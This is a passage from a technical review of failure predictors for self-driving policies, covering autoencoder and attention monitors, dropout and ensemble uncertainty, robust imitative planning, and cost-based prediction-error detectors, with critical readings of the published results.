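An autoencoder with a 16-number code that used the distance from the road centre gave the best results. On new sunny drives, it cut the average number of images that caused likely false alarms from 149 to 3, while the copying method cut it to 9. For failures in the rain, precision three seconds ahead rose from 70% to 90%, and recall rose from 73% to 91%. The rise in recall is surprising, because an autoencoder that rebuilds more scenes well might be expected to raise fewer alarms of every kind. Rain was the only unfamiliar condition in the test, so the gain may not extend to fog or darkness.

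The size of the autoencoder's code affected how much retraining helped. With a two-number code, as in the original SelfOracle, the same method removed only about half of the likely false alarms. A very short code cannot describe all the normal scenes on a track, but a long code may give the autoencoder enough capacity to rebuild dangerous scenes accurately too, and the predictor would then miss them.

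Using the car's current position to identify false alarms is also risky, because a car that will leave the road in four seconds may still be near the centre. The method could mistake a correct early warning for a false alarm and train the autoencoder not to raise the warning next time. This did not matter in the sunny test drives, because DAVE-2 drove them reliably. On a real road, it would be safer to store an image only after the car had continued safely for several seconds.

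### Odd images and familiar mistakes

Reconstruction error predicts failures poorly when an unusual image is harmless. In an example from the 2019 preprint, on one track and with a threshold of 0.025, the error was 0.014 in sunshine, 0.027 in light rain and 0.059 in heavy rain at night. The car left the road only in the heavy rain. In light rain it strayed from the centre but kept going, although the error was above the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.03 would remove this false alarm, but on another track or with a weaker steering network, the same light rain might cause a failure.

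The autoencoder and the steering network are trained separately, so they handle different scenes well. A new scene that the steering network handles better than the autoencoder does leads to a false alarm, and one that the autoencoder handles better may lead to a missed failure. Retraining can reduce this mismatch, but only for scenes the car has already driven through.

A network can also steer wrongly on a familiar image, as the mutants did in sunshine. ThirdEye can detect some of these cases because its score depends on the steering network itself. But an attention map shows which pixels influence the steering, and the steering can depend mostly on the lane markings while the car still turns too little. Stocco and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs a well-trained network to show meaningfully what normal attention looks like. Unlike SelfOracle, ThirdEye also requires access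 to the network's internals.

The Udacity tracks have no other cars. Traffic adds many scenes that look familiar but end badly, such as a car braking ahead on a motorway, which looks ordinary until the gap closes. Such scenes may explain why reconstruction error did little better than chance in Cheng and colleagues' motorway scenario, where the danger came from other drivers instead of the weather, although that test differed from the Udacity one in many other ways.

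### Re-tests and successors

The ThirdEye study also partly re-tested SelfOracle, though it involved some of the same researchers and used the same simulator and steering network. With scores averaged over each window, as in 2020, SelfOracle recognized 71% of the failures in extreme conditions, compared with 76% in the 2020 tests with DAVE-2. The similarity is encouraging, but the 2022 windows were shorter and closer to the failure, and the re-test was not an independent replication.

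Later work from the group moved away from judging the image alone. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) evaluated Bayesian uncertainty measures, which include dropout and are an alternative to ensembles. The distance forecasts by Sharifi and colleagues, also from 2024, tie the score directly to the failure.

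By 2025 SelfOracle had become a baseline for newer tools. Naziri and Stocco found that their testing tool Foresee was 1.42 times as fast as the version guided by SelfOracle. The results for SelfOracle, ThirdEye and weighted retraining all come from simulated images. Tests on physical model cars are needed to measure how much of the performance remains with a real camera.

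## Dropout and ensembles as measures of uncertainty

A steering network normally outputs one angle for each camera image, with no measure of how reliable that angle is. Developers can estimate its reliability by running the image through several slightly different versions of the network and measuring how much their angles differ. Like SelfOracle and ThirdEye, this method needs no recorded failures.

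### Several answers from one image

Dropout switches off random units of a network at each training step, which stops the network from memorizing its training examples. Engineers usually disable dropout after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and pass the same image through the network many times. Different units are off in each pass, so the predicted steering angles differ slightly. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gave the method its theoretical basis by showing that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference, which assigns probabilities to different settings of the network's weights instead of choosing a single setting.

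A deep ensemble consists of several complete networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five networks of the same design as a default. Each starts from different random weights and is trained on the data in a different order.

With either method, the result is a list of M angles, a₁ to a_M. If ā is their average, the variance is:

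v = [(a₁ − ā)² + (a₂ − ā)² + … + (a_M − ā)²] / M

In an invented example, five networks steer through a gentle bend and output 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 degrees. The average is 2.0, and the variance, which is the mean squared difference from the average, is 0.08. When an obstacle blocks the middle of the road, the networks output −8, −6, 7, 8 and 9 degrees. The average is still 2.0, but the variance is 54.8. A car that followed the average would steer the same way in both cases, and only the variance would differ.

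### Dropout before simulated crashes

In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) tested Monte Carlo dropout in the Udacity simulator at about 15 mph. They built one network that output a steering angle and another that classified it into one of 200 ranges, each a quarter of a degree wide. They ran each image through the network 128 times, which a desktop computer could do fast enough to keep up with the simulator's six frames per second.

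For the network with classes, each pass gives a probability for every class. The most useful score was the mutual information, which compares the entropy H of the averaged probabilities p̄ with the average entropy of the separate passes. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many classes:

I = H(p̄) − [H(p₁) + H(p₂) + … + H(p_M)] / M

The score is high when individual passes strongly favour different angles.

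To set the threshold, the team let the car drive until it crashed and recorded the score from one to six seconds before the crash. They also recorded scores before moments of normal driving for comparison, then calculated the recall and false positive rate at each possible threshold. The score was most informative three seconds before a crash, when a threshold of 0.501 gave a recall of 73% and a false positive rate of 28%.

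The paper does not report how often a crash followed an alarm. If one moment in 100 came three seconds before a crash, only 2.6% of alarms would be correct at those two rates. The abstract's claim of predicting crashes "up to five seconds in advance" is also weaker than it sounds. In the first five crashes, the score first crossed the threshold 3.5 to 7.5 seconds before impact, but 28% of safe moments were also above the threshold, so the score would probably cross it at some point in most seven-second stretches of driving. The team also chose the threshold using the same data that produced the 73%.

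In a separate test, the researchers judged whether the network's steering angle would keep the car on the road in each of 200 images. Mutual information identified the unsafe angles with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for the variance of the single-output network.

### Ensembles compared with SelfOracle and ThirdEye

In 2024, Grewal and colleagues compared dropout and ensembles with the two older predictors on 265 failures of DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator. The recordings came from the group's earlier studies and included 21 laps in extreme conditions, 30 in moderate conditions, and drives by faulty networks. The team trained 138 networks and combined them into 30 ensembles of 2 to 120 members. They tested dropout with 63 combinations of dropout rate and number of passes.

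They used the highest score in each window and set the thresholds from normal driving, as in the ThirdEye study. The table gives precision, recall and F3, in that order, averaged over windows one, two and three seconds before the failure. For dropout, it shows the best version, which switched off 5% of units and used 32 passes.

| Predictor | Extreme conditions | Moderate conditions | Faulty networks | Overall |
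|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 22 / 96 / 71% | 26 / 83 / 67% | 63 / 95 / 90% | 37 / 92 / 76% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 42 / 100 / 87% | 91 / 89 / 89% | 100 / 92 / 93% | 78 / 94 / 90% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 42 / 100 / 87% | 96 / 92 / 93% | 100 / 95 / 95% | 79 / 96 / 92% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 / 100 / 100% | 91 / 90 / 90% | 98 / 93 / 93% | 96 / 94 / 94% |
| SelfOracle | 72 / 95 / 92% | 44 / 84 / 76% | 65 / 57 / 57% | 60 / 79 / 75% |
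| ThirdEye | 19 / 94 / 66% | 12 / 75 / 47% | 43 / 95 / 84% | 24 / 88 / 66% |

Ensembles had the best overall scores, and adding dropout passes did not improve results. The five-network ensemble's overall recall was 100% one second before the failure, 97% two seconds before and 84% three seconds before. In moderate weather, recall at three seconds was 70%. At the simulator's 30 mph, the car covers about 40 metres in three seconds. The team cites earlier work in which three seconds was enough to avoid a failure.

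The ensembles also took little time and memory to run. Five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, and 50 took 17.7 milliseconds. Dropout with 32 passes took 13.6 milliseconds, and SelfOracle took 12.8. ThirdEye was about 105 times slower than the ensembles. Fifty networks needed only 1.37 GB of memory because each copy of DAVE-2 takes up 4.7 MB.

SelfOracle scored higher than ThirdEye in this study, the reverse of the 2022 result. Grewal and colleagues attribute the change in scores to defining the windows with each recording's actual frame rate, whereas the earlier work assumed 15 frames. If a detail like that can reverse the order of two predictors, small differences elsewhere in the table are weak evidence that one predictor is better than another.

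### The claim of no false alarms

According to the abstract, ensembles "detected most misbehaviours without any false alarms", even with relatively few networks. The table supports this for faulty networks but not for extreme weather, where 58% of the alarms from the ensembles of 5 and 10 were false and SelfOracle had a higher F3 than either. Only the ensemble of 50 had perfect precision in extreme weather, and in moderate weather its precision three seconds ahead was 72%.

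Grewal and colleagues tried five confidence levels for the thresholds, from 95% to 99.999%, and reported each predictor at the level where it scored best on the test failures. This also gave the predictors an advantage they would not have in use, because a developer would have to choose the level before seeing the failures.

The sample of normal driving was very small, with one sunny drive for each of the three groups of failures. The team used those drives to set the thresholds, and apparently also to count the false alarms, so a low count would partly reflect how the thresholds were set. Even without this overlap, three drives are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. For example, if they contained 600 one-second windows and no false alarms, the true rate could still plausibly be 0.5%, or one false alarm every 200 seconds. The paper, like the ThirdEye paper, also doesn't make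 clear where the team counted the false alarms behind the published precision.

Another problem is that the ensembles apparently did not include the networks that crashed. Older versions of DAVE-2 had driven the car in the recordings, and the team trained new copies to score the images. When a faulty network steers the car towards the verge, healthy networks may disagree because the view is unfamiliar. Their disagreement is a useful warning, and a vehicle could carry a healthy ensemble as a separate monitor. But the test does not show whether an ensemble would detect a fault that all its members had learned.

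### When the copies agree and are wrong

Variance measures disagreement among the networks, not their error. If the bend in the invented example required a steering angle of 12 degrees, all five networks would steer far too little, and the variance would still be 0.08.

The networks in an ensemble are likely to share mistakes because they have so much in common. If every training road had bright lane markings, all five networks may follow a bright line of tar repairs across the lane, because they never learned to tell tar from a marking. Starting each network from different random weights does not add the missing examples. Monte Carlo dropout has the same weakness, probably to a greater degree, because every pass uses weights from a single training run.

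Lakshminarayanan and colleagues wanted ensemble members that were accurate but made different errors. Training each network on a different random sample of the data made their ensembles worse. Such a sample, usually drawn with replacement, contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so each network learns from less data. They therefore trained every network on the full dataset and relied on random initialization and shuffling to make the networks differ. They also warn that even exact Bayesian averaging is not guaranteed to work well on data unlike the training set.

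The image-recognition test by Fridman and colleagues suggests how common such shared mistakes can be. Ensembles are more useful on inputs unlike the training data, where training has constrained the networks less and their answers tend to differ. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found higher uncertainty on out-of-distribution examples, which is consistent with the DAVE-2 tests, where recall was high in extreme weather.

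### Uncertainty about the model and ambiguity in the scene

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) presents a method that estimates both epistemic uncertainty (from the model) and aleatoric uncertainty (from the input). In driving, a scene can also be ambiguous because two different actions are equally good.

*Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) describes a car approaching an obstacle in the middle of the road. The car could pass on the left or the right, but a controller that averages the two steers straight into the obstacle. An ensemble may not reveal this problem. If half the drivers in the training data went left and half went right, a network trained to minimize squared error will learn to output a steering angle near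 zero. Every network in the ensemble will learn the same average, so the variance between their outputs will be small.

*Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) makes the general point that a network with a single numerical output does not represent this kind of uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues have each network output a variance s² as well as its best guess. The variance of the whole ensemble is then:

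V = (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_M²) / M + v

The first term covers ambiguity and noise, and v is the disagreement between the networks from the earlier formula. If each network in the gentle bend predicted a variance of 9, the total would be 9.08, almost all of it from the scene. In a small test on artificial data, this method worked better than the spread of plain networks alone. The DAVE-2 copies tested in 2024 were plain networks, so their score left out the first term.

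Mutual information makes the same separation for networks that choose among classes. If every pass gives left and right a probability of 50% each, the averaged probabilities have the same entropy as each pass, and the mutual information is zero. If half the passes give left a probability of 100% and the other half give right 100%, the average is still 50% each, but each pass has zero entropy, so the mutual information is 0.69 nats. More training data could help in the second case, while in the first the car only needs to pick a side.

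Michelmore and colleagues combined mutual information with a second score, the share of sampled outputs that lie close to the chosen angle. This share falls when the outputs are widely spread or form two groups. In the CARLA simulator, the car slowed down and alerted the operator when the share dropped below 70%, and braked and asked for a takeover below 60%. It also slowed down when the share was higher but the mutual information exceeded 0.45. In unfamiliar conditions, these rules raised the percentage of collision-free drives from 0% to 90%. In the conditions it was trained for, the car never stopped unnecessarily.

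That controller used variational inference, a different approximation to Bayesian inference, and the team set its thresholds after seeing how the scores behaved near the obstacle. The team tested its dropout controller separately, on a roundabout and without the warning rules. That controller drove perfectly in the weather it was trained on, but its overall probability of staying safe fell from 87% to 58% when the team included rain.

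### Diffusion planners and other recent systems

Five copies of DAVE-2 take up less than 25 MB, but current end-to-end planners are much larger. *Mimir* (2025), which presents a diffusion planner, objects that ensembles need considerably more resources to deploy because several models must be trained. Recent driving systems often estimate uncertainty with a single model instead.

A diffusion planner starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a trajectory, so different noise gives different plans. Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025), in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, sampled 128 trajectories at each step in CARLA and made the car brake if the variance of their speeds exceeded a threshold. Sampling many plans added little computing time, and the system ran at 29 frames per second, compared with 33 for the planner it was based on.

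The rule improved the driving score by 1.7% on one set of routes. On a harder set, it cut collisions with other vehicles from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the car exceeded the time limit more often and the overall score did not improve. Despite the word "ensemble" in the title, all 128 plans come from one trained network. Their spread can show that the network has learned several possible manoeuvres for a scene, but not whether a separately trained copy would produce different ones.

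Vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, can provide an uncertainty score with even less computation. In *UNCAP* (2025), the model writes a plan, such as waiting for another vehicle to pass, and the uncertainty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that text. The score requires no extra passes through the model, but a model can assign a high probability to a bad plan.

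Researchers still use these older methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applies both dropout and ensembles to predicted motorway trajectories. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) used Monte Carlo dropout on a policy that receives the positions of other road users instead of camera images. They sorted about 113,000 simulated drives by uncertainty. In the tenth with the lowest uncertainty, the vehicle collided, left the road or failed to finish in 1.01% of drives, compared with 14.96% in the tenth with the highest.

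The ranking is clearly informative, but if every drive in the top tenth triggered an alarm, 85% of the alarms would be false. The study also reports only one score per drive and no lead time, so it does not show whether uncertainty rose before the failure or only once the drive was going wrong. After a simple correction, predicted failure rates differed from the observed ones by 1.4 percentage points on average. This is weak evidence that the scores can give early warning, because a predictor that gave every drive the average failure rate could do as well on that measure.

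Adding dropout to the standard policy also lowered the share of drives that reached their goal without a collision, from 99.29% to 98.50%. Marvi and colleagues raised the share to 99.41% by rewarding half the simulated vehicles in training for making their neighbours' policies more uncertain.

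## Detecting unfamiliar situations and planning through them

In most of the systems described so far, high uncertainty makes the car warn someone, slow down or stop. A planner can also use uncertainty to choose a different path. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) proposed Robust Imitative Planning (RIP), which scores candidate plans with several networks and avoids plans that even one network scores very low.

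### Why a planner can score a bad plan highly

RIP learns from recordings of an expert driver. Each of its networks, called imitative models, estimates how likely the expert would be to follow a given path in a given scene. Let x be the scene and s₁ to s_T the successive positions in a plan y. The model's score is the product of the probability densities of those positions:

q(y | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | s₁, x) × … × p(s_T | s₁, …, s_(T−1), x)

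Training adjusts the network to make the paths the expert drove as probable as possible. The total probability is fixed, so raising the probability of the expert's path lowers the probability of other paths in the same scene. A path onto the pavement in that scene therefore gets a low probability, even though the recordings contain no crashes.

Training does not constrain these scores in scenes unlike the recordings. The network still scores every path, based on whatever features happened to accompany the expert's choices. Suppose all the roads in the training data met at right angles, and the expert drove straight whenever the route continued ahead. At a roundabout, the model might give its highest score to a path straight across the central island.

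Searching for the best plan makes this worse. The planner looks for the highest-scoring path among a huge number, so one bad path with a wrongly high score can cause a crash, even if the model scores most bad paths correctly.

### Choosing the plan with the best worst score

RIP trains K imitative models separately, as an ensemble, and chooses the plan y* that maximizes:

min[log q₁(y | x), …, log q_K(y | x)] + log p(G | y)

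The first term is the lowest of the K scores for the plan. The second term is higher when the plan ends closer to the goal G. A milder version uses the average score instead of the lowest. RIP measures how unfamiliar a scene is by calculating the variance of the K log scores for a plan.

In an invented example, a car reaches its first roundabout, and three models score two plans that end equally close to the goal:

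| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the island | −1 | −2 | −12 | −5 | −12 | 24.7 |
| Around the island | −5 | −6 | −7 | −6 | −7 | 0.7 |

A planner that used only model 1 or model 2 would drive across the island. So would one that averaged the models' scores, because −5 is higher than −6. A planner that used the worst-case rule would compare −12 with −7 and drive around the island. If model 3 had scored the first plan at −16, that plan's average would have dropped to −6.3, and the averaging planner would also have chosen the safe plan.

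RIP raises an alarm only when the models' scores for its chosen plan vary widely. Here the variance is only 0.7 because the models agree on that plan, so there is no alarm even though the scene is unfamiliar. The variance would also be low if all three models gave every available plan a score of −30, even though each score would indicate that an expert would not drive that way. The worst-case rule has a similar limit, because it rejects a bad plan only if at least one model scores it low.

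RIP improves its plan step by step, following the gradient of the score. Filos and colleagues also tried choosing from a library of 64 fixed paths, which was 20 times faster. The library worked equally well in familiar scenes but noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones, probably because its paths came from the expert's driving in the training scenes.

### Results on CARNOVEL

To test RIP, the team built CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks in the CARLA simulator. All the planners learned from CARLA's rule-based autopilot driving in one town. The tests used road layouts and traffic that were not in that training, with 10 trials on each of 27 routes. A trial succeeded if the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

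The baselines included conditional imitation learning, which copies the expert's actions for a given route command, and a deep imitative model, which plans with a single model of the kind RIP uses. Another baseline, learning by cheating, drives from camera images after training with a teacher network that receives exact positions from the simulator. The team tested the teacher too. They also ran a best-case version of RIP, which trusts the highest of the models' scores instead of the lowest. The success rates were:

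| Planner | Unusual turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation learning | 65.7% | 5.5% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| Learning by cheating | 0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 8.0% |
| Its teacher, with exact positions | 2.9% | 65.5% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Single imitative model | 74.3% | 47.1% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| RIP, best case | 68.6% | 50.9% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
| RIP, average | 84.3% | 64.5% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
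| RIP, worst case | 87.1% | 62.7% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

The best-case version is the most informative comparison because it differs only in how it combines the scores. At roundabouts, using the lowest score instead of the highest raised the success rate from 6% to 42%. Training several models is therefore not enough to make a planner robust, and a planner that uses the most favourable score can do worse than one with a single model.

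RIP's advantage over other planners is less certain. In the busy town, the teacher network narrowly beat both recommended versions of RIP, although it used exact positions that a real car would not have. On unusual turns, the worst-case version's lead of 13 percentage points over the single imitative model is smaller than the standard error of its own result. The lead at roundabouts is clearer, but the car still failed in 58% of the trials and committed more infractions per kilometre than it did with learning by cheating.

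Filos and colleagues tested whether the variance could warn of a crash. For each planner, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and recorded the score four seconds before impact. They conclude that RIP's variance was a useful warning but the single model's score for its own plan was not, which is consistent with a bad plan scoring highly in an unfamiliar scene. The paper's text gives no recall or false positive rate for this test, so the test is weaker evidence about prediction than the success rates are about planning.

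The team also ran an open-loop test on 2,073 nuScenes scenes from Boston. The worst-case version's plans were on average 3.29 metres from the recorded path, compared with 3.64 metres for the single model. The researchers could not control how much these scenes differed from the training data, so the result shows better imitation on new recordings but not necessarily recovery in unfamiliar places.

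### Asking an expert and learning from the answer

Choosing the least bad plan does not help if every plan is bad, so the adaptive version, AdaRIP, compares the variance of the chosen plan with a threshold. The car follows the plan if the variance is below the threshold. Otherwise, AdaRIP requests a plan from an expert, which the car follows instead, and stores the scene and the expert's plan. It then updates the models on the stored examples while the trip continues. Filos and colleagues used separate validation data to set the threshold for a chosen miss rate.

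On the CARNOVEL tasks that RIP handled worst, the success rate rose with more expert demonstrations. The expert in these tests was CARLA's autopilot, which can supply a plan immediately. A person in the car would need time to understand the scene and take over, and might make mistakes.

Filos and colleagues acknowledge that AdaRIP needs many examples and is prone to catastrophic forgetting, so learning to handle roundabouts could make it worse at ordinary junctions. An update could also make the threshold unsuitable, because the team set it using the original models' scores. AdaRIP also never requests help when all its models agree on the same wrong plan, so it cannot learn from the failures that most need an early warning.

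### Unfamiliar does not mean harmful

A high variance is a reason for caution, but a car can handle an unfamiliar scene well or crash in a familiar one. How much this matters depends on how common each kind of scene is. Suppose a car drives through 100 unfamiliar scenes and 9,900 familiar ones. It fails in half of the unfamiliar scenes and 1% of the familiar ones, which gives 50 failures in unfamiliar scenes and 99 in familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes would raise 50 alarms in scenes without a failure and miss about two thirds of all failures.

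Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested this idea on image classifiers. They combined 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two kinds of network and simulated a detector that identified unfamiliar images perfectly. When the unfamiliar images showed classes the networks had not been trained on, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the networks' errors. The errors it missed were on familiar images. It caught a smaller share when the team changed the brightness or sharpness of the images, or deliberately altered them to make the network misclassify them. In those tests the detector also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

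It is also hard to say when an image becomes unfamiliar. One of the networks classified 94% of the original test images correctly, 80% after moderate brightening and 38% after extreme brightening. Any brightness level chosen as the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar is arbitrary. An error is much easier to define, at least when the right answer is known.

Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging a detector by the errors it catches. In their comparison of six detectors, this changed which one looked best. The recommendation also affects training, because a detector that learns what "normal" looks like from every training image will accept images like those the network misclassifies. Leaving out the misclassified images raised one detector's average recall from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. Developers could similarly train a driving monitor without recordings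 in which the policy drove badly.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), a review of monitors for perception systems, makes the same case for counting errors. It still recommends that developers test each kind of unfamiliar input separately, because a monitor that catches errors in fog may miss an overturned lorry. The kind of input also affects which response will work. A backup sensor can replace a faulty camera, but it will not help a network label a dog correctly if the network has no category for dogs.

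*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitors to camera-based aircraft landing, still treats unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for model errors. In driving, Advani and colleagues likewise found that the unusualness of VAD's camera data hardly predicted its planning failures.

### Prediction errors that affect the plan

Even a wrong prediction may be harmless to the automated vehicle. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a nearby car that the automated vehicle predicts will stay in its lane. The error is dangerous if the car turns into the automated vehicle's lane, but if the car turns the other way, the prediction is just as wrong and the automated vehicle has more room.

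Their detector distinguishes these cases using the planner's cost, which rises when a situation gets worse, for example because another vehicle is too close. The prediction module generates M possible futures for the other road user, and the planner calculates a cost for each. When the predicted moment arrives, the detector compares the actual cost c with the M predicted costs and raises an alarm if c is at least as high as the (n + 1)th highest of them. In the example, the turn into the lane raises the cost above most of the predictions, while the turn away lowers it.

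Farid and colleagues define an anomaly as an actual cost in the top share p of the costs that the prediction module considers possible. The detector sees only M samples of those costs, so it can raise an alarm when the actual cost is not in that top share. The probability of this error is at most:

B = Σ (from i = 0 to n) C(M, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(M − i)

Here C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from M. With p = 5%, n = 0 and M = 59, the alarm requires a cost at least as high as each of the 59 predicted costs, and B is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The corresponding limit on misses is 1 − B, or 95.2%, which is too weak to be a useful guarantee. The formula can give a developer a strong limit on false alarms or on misses, but not on both.

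The limits also concern high costs, which do not always mean danger. The team tested the detector on 260 scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives with a simulator, and labelled harmful prediction errors by inspecting plots of the predicted and actual paths. A version designed to keep misses below 5% missed 13.9% of the labelled errors. The best setting in the test treated roughly the top 35% of costs as anomalies, rather than the 5% the team had assumed.

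They compared the detector with time-to-collision, two existing tests for rising costs, and a reachability check, which raises an alarm if a collision is possible when the other road user behaves as badly as it can. A further baseline raised an alarm whenever the other road user's movement was unlikely according to the prediction module, whether or not it mattered to the plan. At the best threshold for each method, chosen on the test data, the results were:

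| Detector | AUROC | False positive rate | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-relevant detector | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Partial cost test | 0.932 | 18.5% | 5.8% |
| Uniform cost test | 0.912 | 10.6% | 11.5% |
| Time-to-collision | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Reachability check | 0.862 | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Unlikely movement | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% |

The wide gap between the three methods that track the planner's cost and the one that looks for unlikely movements is good evidence for separating harmful errors from surprising ones. A second test, on collision-free recordings of human drivers, also supports this distinction. The method that looks for unlikely movements raised an alarm in 58.5% of the prediction periods, compared with about 6% for the task-relevant detector.

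False alarms remain a problem. Only about 90 of the 2,568 prediction periods in the first test (3.5%) contained a harmful error. At the rates in the table, the task-relevant detector would raise about 83 correct alarms and 208 false ones, a precision of 28%. It also responds only after the other road user's behaviour has raised the cost, so it detects a prediction error that has already occurred. The alarm may still come well before a collision, but the published results do not include lead times.

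### Testing the scene and the plan together

*REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines a test for unfamiliar scenes with an estimate of whether the plan is dangerous, and treats a situation as safe only if it passes both. It works with the internal scene descriptions of existing planners, and the team tried it on four (PlanTF, PLUTO, GameFormer and PlanScope).

The scene test uses flow matching, a method from generative AI. A network learns a velocity field u that gradually moves points from a simple distribution p₀ to the scene descriptions found in training. To test a new scene z₁, REDOUBT runs the movement backwards to a starting point z₀ and calculates:

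log p₁(z₁) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ ∇·u_t(z_t) dt

The integral accounts for how much the movement stretches or squeezes the space around the point. A low result means the scene is unlike the training data.

Another network estimates the plan's risk of a collision and of leaving the road. Its training labels come from geometry, so the team did not need recorded crashes. They covered the vehicle's outline with circles of radius R and measured the distance d from each circle's centre to the nearest obstacle. The collision penalty is exp(R − d) − 1 when d is less than R, and zero otherwise. A plan counts as risky if its average penalty exceeds a threshold. REDOUBT then combines the scene score and the risk estimates with the planner's confidence in its candidate paths.

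Wang and colleagues tested the system on nuPlan, which sorts its recordings into 73 scenario types. They treated the more common half of the types, which make up 95% of the data, as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar. In closed-loop tests where other road users could react, the system recognized unfamiliar types with an average AUROC of 0.821 over the four planners, compared with 0.757 for the best existing method. Its average AUROC was 0.757 for collisions that were the vehicle's fault and 0.795 for leaving the road, compared with 0.657 and 0.671 for a baseline that used only the planner's confidence.

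These scores are still too low for a practical alarm on their own. To catch 95% of the at-fault collisions, REDOUBT would also have to flag 58% of the cases without such a collision. At the threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar scenes, it accepted 61% of the unfamiliar ones.

The team's main result is a recall of 90.5% for the full system, compared with 55.3% and 65.7% for two baselines. But the 90.5% figure counts every unfamiliar scene as unsafe, including those the car drove through without a violation, which contribute 10.7 percentage points of it. Familiar scenes with a violation, which only the plan test is meant to catch, contribute 1.2 points. The paper gives no false positive rate alongside the recall, which matters because a monitor that raised an alarm in every scene would have a recall of 100%.

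Combining the tests still makes sense. In one example, PlanScope's plan for a left turn through dense traffic led to a collision, but its training data included that type of scenario, so a test for unfamiliar scenes would not have flagged it. The argument is weaker where it claims that an unfamiliar scene must be unsafe when the planner is confident. A rare type of scenario may be easy, and counting it as a failure repeats the problem that Guérin and colleagues identified.

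Wang and colleagues also compared REDOUBT with the variance score from RIP in an open-loop test. They replaced plans with the human driver's path, starting with those each method predicted would be least accurate, and measured the remaining error. With PLUTO, the area under the error curve was 0.297 for REDOUBT and 0.350 for the variance score, compared with 0.277 for a perfect ordering. REDOUBT was also closer to the perfect ordering with the other three planners. This advantage is expected because one of REDOUBT's networks learns to predict this error directly, while the variance score measures only disagreement.

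### Planning with uncertain perception

When REDOUBT flags a plan, the vehicle needs a fallback or a human to take over. *SUPER-AD* (2025) applies RIP's idea of changing the plan itself to an end-to-end planner. It estimates the uncertainty of its perception by sampling from the range of its network's possible outputs, and accounts for that uncertainty when it plans a path, whereas RIP measures how much its models disagree about a path.

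*SUPER-AD* criticizes an earlier approach that detects each road boundary as a line and attaches a confidence level to it. If the network draws the line in the wrong place, the confidence level may also be wrong, just when the planner most needs it. Estimating uncertainty across the surrounding area instead could let a car keep away from parts of the road it perceives poorly, without an alarm or a stop, but only if the network marks those parts as uncertain.

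## Whether a driving policy can predict its own failures

RIP and SUPER-AD both rely on a driving system's estimate of its own uncertainty. Researchers hold three different positions on how far to trust such estimates.

One view is that the policy's own confidence is enough to predict its failures. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and output actions. Some build each action from a fixed set of options and assign a probability to every option. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a study of robots, combines the probabilities of the chosen options into a confidence score. Like the score in *UNCAP*, it needs no extra passes through the model, and it draws on everything the policy perceives. However, the policy may be overconfident, since a cyclist it overlooks won't lower its confidence. *CalVLA* (2026), also about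 robots, points out that imitating demonstrations does not explicitly teach a policy whether its behaviour will succeed.

Another position is that the policy's internal states contain signs of coming failure even when its output looks confident, and that a small added network can learn to detect them. A planner reduces a detailed representation of the scene to a few points on a path, and signs of difficulty may be lost in the process. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) argues that a robot's internal states contain information about coming failures that its actions and camera images do not show. But the added network can use only information that the policy represents, and a new version of the policy may represent that information differently.

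The remaining position is that a separate predictor does as well or better with only the policy's inputs and outputs, as Kuhn tried to show at BMW. Such a predictor can monitor a policy whose internals are secret, and it need not share the policy's mistakes. For example, *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a vision-language model the front-camera image with the planned path drawn on it and asks whether the path is safe. But a second model must interpret the scene from scratch, and it may do this less well than the policy does.

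### When a policy trusts the wrong plan

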